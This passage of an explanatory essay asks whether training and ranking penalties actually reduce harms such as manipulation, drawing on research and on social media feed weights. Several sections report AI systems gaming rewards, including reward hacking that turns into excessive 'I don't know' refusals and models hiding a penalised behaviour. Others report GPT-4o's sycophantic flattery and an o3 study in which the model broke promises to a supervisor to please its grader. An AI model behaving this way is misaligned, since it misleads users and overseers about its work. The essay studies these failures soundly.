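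| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

Violations fell by 82%, and productive actions rose, so the agent wasn't avoiding violations by doing nothing. The small difference in completed tasks is within the variation between runs. But both agents failed about nine in ten tasks, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance.

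Better conduct didn't always lead to better results. In a software-repair test, a similar method taught an 8-billion-parameter model to run tests and edit code several times as often, but the model fixed practically no bugs. Part of the change was expected because the method rewarded running tests. Penalised habits, such as repeating a command that had just failed, also became less common, which is less circular evidence that the training worked.

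### Rules and judges

Every penalty that worked in these experiments had a rule that a program could check. A program could also check whether a system replaced the article a user tapped, but not whether it manipulated the user. Li and Shi ran a test closer to the manipulation case in simulated airline customer service, where success depends on what the customer wants and what the airline's policy allows. General rules, such as confirming before taking an action, led the agent to inaction. Rules derived from the airline's policy avoided this, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained on results alone.

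The researchers then replaced the rules with a judge, which was the same model as the agent. The judge was fairly good at detecting failures that broke no explicit rule. It scored 0.63 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms, while a set of policy rules scored 0.23. But when the judge's verdicts became the training reward, the agent's results fell to zero, while an agent trained on results alone improved from 0.09 to 0.50. A judge that detects bad behaviour fairly well can therefore still be useless as a training reward.

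In another test, the judge caught every violation that a rule would have caught, and about 6% of its accusations were false. Training on the rule reduced violations to 0.38 per attempt, while training on the judge left them at 0.94. The rule's average success rate was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. This suggests that the rule was not decisive in every run, although Li and Shi say it was.

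The conclusion that learned judges are poor training rewards in general seems too strong, since the counselling experiment used a judge to apply the penalties and the benchmark scores improved. That judge was a separate model that checked for specific habits, and the preference score still supplied the main reward. Those differences may explain the better result, but no experiment has isolated them.

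The study also needs independent confirmation more than most. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that make phone calls for customers. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent did the planning, programming, experiments and writing while the researchers directed it by voice.

### The price of "I don't know"

A language model can also avoid penalties by declining to answer. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer difficult questions by searching Wikipedia. Models rewarded only for correct answers almost never replied "I don't know" when they had not found one, so the researchers added a reward of 0.5 for that reply.

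This was formally a reward, but it has the same effect as a penalty on wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, an admission 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, subtracting 0.5 from each gives +0.5, 0 and −0.5. The differences between the scores stay the same, and the training method depends only on those differences.

For a 3-billion-parameter model, the average results on four sets of questions were:

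| When "I don't know" earned 0.5 | "I don't know" replies | Correct, all questions | Correct, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Practically none | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Always | 53.1% | 30.6% | 62.4% |
| Only if all attempts at the question failed | 35.2% | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| Same, but suspended while the model was exploring | 16.8% | 44.8% | 52.8% |

Liu and colleagues call the result of the fixed reward "reward hacking", but it is also the behavior the reward encouraged. When a model earns 0.5 for admitting it doesn't know, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above one half (ignoring partial credit for nearly correct answers). A model that gets 45% of questions right should therefore decline a great many of them. The designers disliked the outcome because the reward penalized the loss of a correct answer less than they thought it should.

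Restricting the reward for giving up to questions on which all eight attempts failed helped less than one might expect. The model's own behaviour affects how often all eight fail. Suppose each real attempt at a question has a 20% chance of success. If the model makes eight real attempts, they all fail about 17% of the time. If it makes two and gives up on the other six, the chance that all eight fail rises to 64%, so the reward applies far more often.

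The full method avoids much of this by mostly withholding the reward until accuracy stops improving. After that, it withholds the reward on questions where the model is still trying varied answers. An ordinarily trained model also failed to answer about three-quarters of the questions that the resulting model declined. On the remaining quarter, users lost answers that a similar model could have found.

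The same term with the same size of reward therefore produced refusal rates from 17% to 53%, depending on when it applied. A penalty on manipulation could similarly produce an assistant that avoids giving advice at all. It would do very well on measures of manipulation but would fail to warn people whose plans were dangerous.

### Changing a marker

Some penalties apply to a word or phrase that usually accompanies a behaviour. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, trained Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains, on tasks with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reflection words, such as "wait", often appear where a model goes back over its work. A penalty cut the number of listed reflection words from 7.3 to 0.6 per answer.

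The 92% drop shows that the penalty changed the model's vocabulary. The model may also have stopped rechecking its work, or it may have kept rechecking but used different words, and the count can't distinguish between the two. To find out, researchers could plant an error early in a solution and compare how often the model corrects it before and after training. If corrections stayed as common while "wait" disappeared, the penalty would have changed only the wording.

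Designers of a coding model may only want to remove the marker, since that makes answers shorter. A penalty on manipulation also needs to reduce the pressure on the user. Penalizing phrases such as "you'll regret it" could remove them from an assistant's replies and leave that pressure as strong as before. In the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, two versions of a model were about equally persuasive on public policy, even though the share of replies with manipulative tactics differed greatly between them.

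Training against a detector can also teach a model to conceal the behaviour instead of giving it up.

### Behaviour too rare to penalise

As in the Atari games, a penalty that works soon leaves few examples of the penalized behavior to act on. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* with a very small model, DistilGPT2. They gave it a single prompt, "This man is a", and let it add at most two tokens (words or parts of words). With so few possible endings, they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive one instead of estimating it from samples.

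The reward came from a classifier that recognises toxic language. Two standard training methods quickly made offensive endings less likely, but further training achieved little more. Zhao and colleagues then trained a second model to find low-reward endings that the first model could still produce, and directly lowered their probability. The probability of an offensive ending kept falling and finished much lower than with the standard methods, with almost no difference in average reward.

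The average reward therefore did not show the improvement, and it would not have shown the remaining risk either. The example is tiny, and larger models may generalise better, since penalising one offensive phrase can also make similar ones less likely. But the problem with sampling grows with the number of possible replies. The counselling model of Baldo and colleagues produced about 100,000 replies during training, at 512 per step. A form of manipulation that occurs once in a million replies would probably not have appeared among them, so the penalties would not have been applied to it.

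## Do penalties change deployed products?

Social media feeds already penalise posts that users are likely to reject. Many, including Pinterest's home feed, rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, such as clicks, likes, dismissals and reports. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, call this the most common approach in practice and cite public descriptions of its use in Facebook's and TikTok's feeds. Facebook uses thousands of signals to make its predictions, according to Meta's *Ranking and Content*.

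The penalties are negative weights on actions such as dismissing or reporting a post. Users override the system through these actions, so a fall in them may mean less harm or only less reporting.

### Twitter's weights in 2023

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and the repository's documentation listed a weight for each of ten predicted actions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the two negative weights as −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. A like had a weight of 0.5, so one report weighed as much as 738 likes.

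The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so that ratio is easy to misread. A third-party guide, *Engagement Weight Calculator*, gives an example with invented probabilities. The table shows the completed arithmetic for that example, with an added 1-in-10,000 chance of a report.

| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
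|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Retweet | 10% | 1 | +0.10 |
| Reply | 5% | 13.5 | +0.68 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 1% | 75 | +0.75 |
| Opening the conversation and joining in | 15% | 11 | +1.65 |
| Negative feedback | 2% | −74 | −1.48 |
| Report | 0.01% | −369 | −0.04 |

The report term has the smallest effect despite having the largest weight. The 2% chance of negative feedback cancels almost half of the positive total, while the chance of a report cancels about 1% of it. If the chance of a report rose to 1%, that term alone would be −3.69 and would push the whole score below zero. A large weight on a rare event therefore barely changes the scores of most posts, but sharply lowers the scores of the few with a higher chance of being reported.

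The table omits three weights: 12 for opening the author's profile and engaging there, 10 for staying in the conversation for at least two minutes, and 0.005 for watching half of a video. All the positive weights add up to 123, a third of the 369 penalty for a report. A post with more than a one-in-three chance of being reported would therefore have scored below zero even if every positive action had been certain.

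According to Twitter's documentation, engineers originally set the weights so that each term contributed about equally on average, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Under the original scheme, a weight for reports 738 times as large as the weight for likes mostly means that reports are about 738 times as rare. It doesn't show how much harm the company thought a report represented.

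Even careful readers disagreed about the list. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics equated a reply with 27 retweets in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* With the weights above, a reply is worth 13.5 retweets or 27 likes, so the centre may have used an earlier version or mixed up the units. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. The institute also warned that platforms change such weights often.

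### What X released in 2026

X, as Twitter is now called, released a new version of its code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists the actions that the new model predicts, among them "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting, all of which lower a post's score. Numbers followed in a second release in mid-August, the subject of Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). Social Media Today gives the negative weights, and a walk-through of the repository, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives the positive ones:

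| Predicted action | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Not interested | Part of −74 | −43 |
| Mute | Part of −74 | −59 |
| Block | Part of −74 | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The report penalty has fallen from 738 to 468 times the weight of a like, but risen from 27 to 47 times the weight of a reply. These ratios don't show whether the feed now penalises reportable posts more, because X has also replaced the model that predicts the probability of each action. If the new model predicts higher probabilities of a report, the penalty could be stronger than before despite its smaller weight.

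People soon cited the figure of 468 to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code now contains a long comment explaining why this is wrong. Rare actions need larger weights to affect the score at all, which may also be why a block has a smaller weight than a mute.

Two later steps limit what the penalties can do. When the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the post's score into a narrow band just above zero, so a heavier penalty only changes the order of posts already at the bottom. Separate rules can also remove a post outright, which works as a constraint. A post is exempt from 26 of those checks if the user follows its author.

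However, the published weights don't show how much the penalties change what users see. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing part of the code makes the feed much easier to understand, and the NYU centre noted in 2023 that the release lacked the data and many of the parameters. To measure the penalties' effect, X would have to set those weights to zero for some users and compare their feeds with those of other users.

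An easier first check is to calculate how much of the score each term supplies. At Pinterest, Zhou and colleagues found that the terms for saves and for views of related items made up almost 90% of the total. A penalty among the remaining terms would therefore rarely change the order of posts unless the predicted probability of the penalized action varied widely between posts.

### Survey answers in TikTok's feed

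Reports and dislikes are scarce, partly because the buttons are not prominent. TikTok therefore asks some users about a video they have just seen. One survey asks whether they liked it. Another asks whether it is suitable for the platform and, if not, whether it is sexual, violent, hateful, disgusting or something else. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the answers, multiplied each prediction by a weight, and added the results to the existing score.

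People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them, so the researchers trained a second model to predict each person's probability of responding and weighted each answer by the inverse of that probability. Suppose TikTok sends 1,000 surveys each to an eager group and a reluctant group. The eager group returns 100 answers, including 5 complaints, and the reluctant group returns 20, including 2 complaints. The raw complaint rate is 7 in 120, or 5.8%. Weighting the eager answers by 10 and the reluctant ones by 50 gives 150 in 2,000, or 7.5%, the average of the two groups' rates of 5% and 10%.

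After launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The model learned to predict those survey answers, so the drop in that share mainly shows that the ranking responded to the new terms. Reports and dislikes are better evidence because the model did not train on them, but they are not fully independent, since the researchers also used them to compare versions of the model before the live tests.

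Reports could have fallen because users reported less of what they disliked, not because they saw less of it. But the change did not alter the report button, and the ranking compares videos for one viewer at a time. A prediction that reflected only how readily she complains would move all her candidate videos by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. The feed could still have shifted towards objectionable videos that people tolerate without reporting. The survey makes that less likely, because it includes people who would never have looked for the report button, and its complaint rate fell by a similar amount.

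The effects are small, with about 982 of every 1,000 reports remaining. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and they acknowledge that some users may have answered the surveys at random.

### A questionnaire as a training loss

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that puts users' survey answers into the training loss instead of the ranking formula. The survey, a small box under the video that reads "Are you satisfied with this video?", appears on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so the company gets an answer for at most one view in 10,000.

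With so little data, ordinary training would let clicks and watch time swamp the answers. The researchers gave the questionnaire its own small set of parameters, which only the answers update. The total loss has three parts:

L = behaviour loss + λ1 × questionnaire loss + λ2 × alignment loss

The questionnaire loss trains the extra parameters to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. The alignment loss then pushes the main model towards the same order. In offline tests, removing the alignment loss made the rankings worse, even though the main model still had access to the extra parameters' output.

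The researchers tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app, using 5.1% of the traffic:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |

The live test measured its main result with the same question used to train the system, so it can't show whether people were more satisfied in ways the question misses. The question also appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video. People who swiped away immediately were never asked, so a feed could improve its score if dissatisfied viewers left before the question appeared.

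Still, watch time rose in both settings, which is some evidence against the common worry that listening to users must reduce engagement. The seven-day test was too short to show whether the increase lasts, and more watch time is not in itself good for the user.

### Fixed weights that stop working

A penalty can lose its effect without anyone changing its weight. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from YouTube, where engineers try to keep secondary objectives at a certain level while pursuing user satisfaction. When they changed a model's design, one secondary objective moved by 13.15%. After they let the system reset its own weights to meet stated limits, the same change moved the objective by 1.46%.

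*ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that does this for every experiment. It uses a small share of requests on which YouTube shows two randomly chosen videos in prominent places. For each possible weight, the system works out which video in each pair would have ranked higher and averages the relevant property over the winners. It then picks the smallest weight that meets the limit. For example, if at least half of the winners must have some property, and 48% have it at a weight of 0, 51% at 0.1 and 53% at 0.2, the system picks 0.1. It repeats the search regularly, for example every day.

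To test it, the engineers used a model they knew would disturb the objectives. The first objective fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatic weight. The smaller drop is still nearly three times the 0.8% shift that routine retraining causes. The second objective moved by 0.39% with the fixed weight and by 0.03% with the automatic one.

Both YouTube studies measured the quantity being limited, which is reasonable for engineers who only want to know whether a limit holds. But the two objectives in the second study were a property of videos and the ranking of different formats, and neither measures harm to users. The results apply to a penalty meant to protect users in one respect, since a company could leave its published weight on reports unchanged while a new model made the penalty much weaker.

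### Pinterest's sweep

Zhou and colleagues show how a company can see a trade-off before choosing a weight. Their controller has a single dial that sets how much views of related items count relative to saves. They estimated the results of 25 settings from logged data, then tried three of them on live traffic for two weeks:

| Dial setting | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related views, predicted | Related views, live |
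|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The predictions ranked the three settings correctly on both measures, and their correlation with the live results was above 0.98. That correlation is based on three points and does not reflect errors in the size of the predicted changes. At the middle setting, for example, both measures were predicted to rise, but the live test found practically no change in related views.

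The gains came from fitting the weights to each request. When the engineers gave everyone the controller's average weights instead, saves fell slightly. Both measures in the sweep were forms of engagement that the objective also included. Pinterest monitored negative feedback during the tests but did not include it in the trade-off being adjusted. The same method would work for a penalty, plotting reports against engagement.

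### Facebook's reaction weights

The best-documented changes to a platform's weights are Facebook's, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to regulators and journalists in 2021. The Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017, Facebook's formula counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language and low-quality news.

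Facebook lowered the weight on angry reactions in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The company's researchers reported that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. Facebook judged the result by the kinds of post people saw. A fall in angry reactions would have been much weaker evidence, because that was the signal the company had changed. Facebook had removed a reward for provoking anger, which is not quite the same as adding a penalty.

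Another change did reduce usage. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020) reports that Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that many people saw were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad and ranked those posts lower. This reduced objectionable material, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting the posts less, and the company approved that version.

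Facebook in effect ran a small penalty sweep, with business concerns limiting how high λ could go. The penalty worked at the higher weight, but Facebook chose the lower one because of the effect on visits. Neither article gives enough figures to estimate how much protection users lost. The two cases don't conflict, because dropping a signal that mostly promotes unwanted posts may have little effect on visits, while a broad demotion also lowers the ranking of content that brings people back.

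### YouTube's buttons, tested from outside

Users can also test a penalty by pressing the button that is supposed to trigger it. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Ricks and McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube videos and recorded more than 500 million recommendations. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group.

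They then counted how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected one. Research assistants judged the similarity of about 44,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements rated the rest. Compared with sending nothing, the four options prevented the following shares of unwanted recommendations:

| Feedback sent | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
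| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla, not YouTube, chose the similarity measure, so these figures don't evaluate the system on the target it optimizes. They show that the buttons have some effect but most unwanted recommendations still get through. A company that only counted clicks on "not interested" would miss this, because people who decide the button is useless stop pressing it.

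YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This defence is reasonable for a viewer who disliked one video about politics but still wants others. The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrettable recommendations, so they may have been stricter than most viewers.

### Experiments that measure people

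Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about posts from the top of their ranked feeds and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The ranked feed contained more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. Among political posts, 62% expressed anger in the ranked feed, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

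People liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, but liked the ranked political posts less. They also said the ranked posts made them feel worse about the other political side. The researchers collected these answers in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its weights. If the penalties of −74 and −369 already applied, they had not stopped the feed from amplifying political posts that users said they didn't want. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, since few people report or mute a post merely because it is angry.

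The study compared whole feeds, so it can't isolate the effect of the penalties. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but it tended to favor posts from people's own political side, mostly by removing posts from the other side. A measure of satisfaction can therefore improve while another possible harm increases.

In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for hostility towards the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved high-scoring posts down the feed for some people and up for others, while control groups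 kept the usual order.

The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostility became about two points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers say a change of this size normally takes about three years in the United States. They found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans.

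This live test comes closest to showing that a penalty on content can change what happens to people. The ranking used the language model's score, while the outcome was each person's answer to a separate question. The two halves of the experiment also had opposite results, which makes an accidental cause less likely. However, two points is a small shift, and ten days of answers can't show how long it lasts. The extension worked on top of X's ranking without retraining it, so X's optimiser had little opportunity to adapt to the demotion.

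### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot training adds up reward signals much as feed ranking adds up predictions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, then a longer one, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

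According to the longer account, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

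OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 0.5 lower on the ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, the frank reply gets the higher total score as long as the weight on ratings is below 0.6. Above that, the flattering reply gets the higher total, even though it still scores 0.3 lower on the primary signal.

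Several checks failed to stop the release:

- The automated evaluations looked good, and none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a live test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Expert testers did not name sycophancy as a problem, though some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The live test was especially likely to mislead because it measured users' approval of a model that OpenAI had just trained on users' approval, and a flattering model should score well on that measure.

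### Sycophancy as a reward signal

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, the company scored replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early measurements of live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

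GPT-5's sycophancy penalty is a manipulation penalty, or close to one, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Measured sycophancy fell a long way from GPT-4o's level, both in a test set and in real conversations. But the reported outcome is again a sycophancy score, and OpenAI does not establish that it is independent of the score used in training. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the penalty.

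Reliance on the chatbot is harder to measure. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. After further training, replies that broke its guidelines on such attachment became about 80% less common in live traffic, by the company's own classification. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the retrained model than from GPT-4o. The two figures have different baselines, but the clinicians' judgement is closer to independent. Both figures measure what the model wrote, not whether users came to depend on it less.

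In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two universities published *Who's in Charge?*, a study that looks for signs of a chatbot's influence on its users. They had a language model sort about 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find cases where Claude might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing a personal message that the user sends unchanged. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300.

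Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average. Ratings were lower when there were signs that people had acted on the chatbot's judgement and regretted it. Training on ratings given during the conversation would therefore reward some of the influence that users later wish they had resisted.

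## What evidence would show that a penalty works?

A company that says its manipulation penalty works is claiming that raising the penalty's weight causes the system to manipulate people less in the settings where they use it, without an equal rise in another form of the same harm. Companies and researchers often show only that the objective includes the penalty, that the penalty's value fell during training, or that the finished system did well on a test, all of which can be true even if the penalty has no effect.

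*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the reward formula alone is not enough to tell whether a penalty matters. It compares language models trained to turn written descriptions into formal process models, with and without a penalty for invalid output. Both models had the same reward formula, but removing the penalty made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B, which had already learned to produce valid output from worked examples. In Qwen 2.5 14B, removing it lowered the score for correct syntax from 0.888 to 0.750 and raised another quality score from 0.923 to 0.964. Without the penalty, Qwen gave nearly the same simple structure for every description.

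A fall in the penalty term's value is weak evidence that the penalty works, because the value might also have fallen with the penalty's weight set to zero. Good test scores can mislead too, as they did for the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings.

### What training selects

More generally, an objective is not a reliable guide to behaviour, because training keeps whatever behaviour scored well on the training examples, and many different rules can score equally well on them.

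Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people wrongly expect a trained system to adopt its reward as a goal. In the training methods Turner considers, a reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur, and those computations need not concern reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training reinforces reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. Turner also cites evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it.

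Likewise, if the news assistant's least manipulative recommendations in training happened to have dull headlines, the penalty would reinforce dull headlines as much as it discouraged manipulation.

*when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection to the argument from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a model of the environment. Part of the disagreement is over words, since an algorithm can maximise reward while the policy it produces has learned something else. Turner's essay also leaves open whether the argument applies to pretrained language models. Their pretraining data includes text about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to reason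 about them.

Experiments have shown goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward came from a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

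*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained with an explicit penalty. It gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, did not make this mistake. A driving assistant could likewise learn to avoid an override penalty in ordinary traffic and then hold back in an emergency unlike anything in its training.

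These were small agents in simple games. A more recent study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), used a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

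| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. This counts against the view that reward has only a minor influence on what trained systems do. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the method can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose. The trend also comes from a single training run, and the researchers had to refine their documents many times to get reliable results.

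A system can keep its penalty low during training without becoming less manipulative. It may have learned a habit that happened to keep the penalty low, or it may have learned to satisfy whoever is scoring it. A good test therefore needs conditions in which a system that had learned either of these would behave differently from one that had become less manipulative.

### Runs that differ only in the penalty

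The basic test compares two systems with the same starting model, data and length of training, one of which has a penalty weight of zero. This rules out the rest of the training as the cause of any difference between them.

Comparing a penalised model with one trained without penalties can also reveal an effect that a before-and-after comparison would miss. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the average number of bad habits per reply nearly tripled during training without penalties. With penalties, it ended close to where it had started, at less than half the unpenalised model's final average.

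One training run with the penalty and one without it are not enough, because training involves chance. A random seed sets details such as the order of the training examples, and a different seed gives a different model. In the most extreme case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five training runs of a small Llama model that differed only in their seed had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

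Suppose the share of manipulative replies varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so two runs with the same penalty weight would differ by more than 4.2 points about a third of the time. With five runs at each weight, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.9 points. Collecting more conversations from the same two models would not reduce the variation between runs.

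Researchers should also try several weights, since an effect that recurs across a penalty sweep is harder to put down to luck. Theory makes one firm prediction about such a sweep. Let policy 1 have the lowest total at weight λ1, with prediction loss P1 and manipulation score M1, and let policy 2 have the lowest total at a higher weight λ2. Then

P1 + λ1M1 ≤ P2 + λ1M2

P2 + λ2M2 ≤ P1 + λ2M1

Adding the two lines and cancelling P1 and P2 leaves (λ2 − λ1)(M2 − M1) ≤ 0. Because λ2 is the larger weight, M2 can't exceed M1. So a perfect optimiser never gets a worse manipulation score at a higher weight, but the score may stay flat and then drop suddenly, as in the three-policy example.

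Comparing the score used in training with how much people are actually manipulated helps to locate a failure. If the score rises with the penalty's weight by more than chance would explain, the optimiser is failing to optimise the objective. If the score falls as predicted but people are manipulated just as much, the score is a poor measure of manipulation.

### Measures from outside the training

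To tell those two failures apart, researchers need a measure that nobody used to train or tune the system. Such a measure rules out the explanation that the system has only learned to do well on its own score, which remained possible with the sum that Carroll and colleagues reported for their recommenders.

Human ratings of a system's conversations could show whether a penalty works, but they can be unreliable. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' replies, even with a shared and calibrated scoring guide. Researchers should therefore have several people rate the same conversations without knowing which system produced them, and report how often the raters agree. Counts of user reports are a poor substitute because they also depend on how willing people are to report.

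Researchers have to measure more than the penalised behaviour, because a system may replace it with another kind of manipulation. Suppose a penalty cuts guilt-tripping from 20 conversations in 100 to 5, while misleading omissions rise from 10 to 22. Guilt-tripping has fallen by 75%, but if the two behaviours are equally harmful and never occur in the same conversation, the total has fallen only from 30 to 27. Researchers can guard against missing this by listing the likely substitutes before they see any results. They should also have someone read a sample of conversations without the list, because the substitute may be one nobody expected.

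Tests of a penalty also need to check whether the system is simply doing less. Suppose an assistant gives advice in 80 conversations out of 100 and manipulates the user in 16 of those 80. With a penalty, it gives advice in 40 and manipulates the user in 8. Manipulation has halved, but one piece of advice in five is still manipulative, and half as many people get advice. Reporting both how often the assistant gives advice and what share of that advice is manipulative would show that manipulation fell only because the assistant gave less advice.

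A system may also behave better only because it has become worse at its task. Zhao and colleagues addressed this objection in a test that added a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which forces a trade-off between reward and avoiding bad outputs. Their method made bad outputs less likely than a comparison method did, at a similar average reward. A sweep of manipulation penalties could do the same by comparing systems with equal prediction loss.

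### New settings, and life without the penalty

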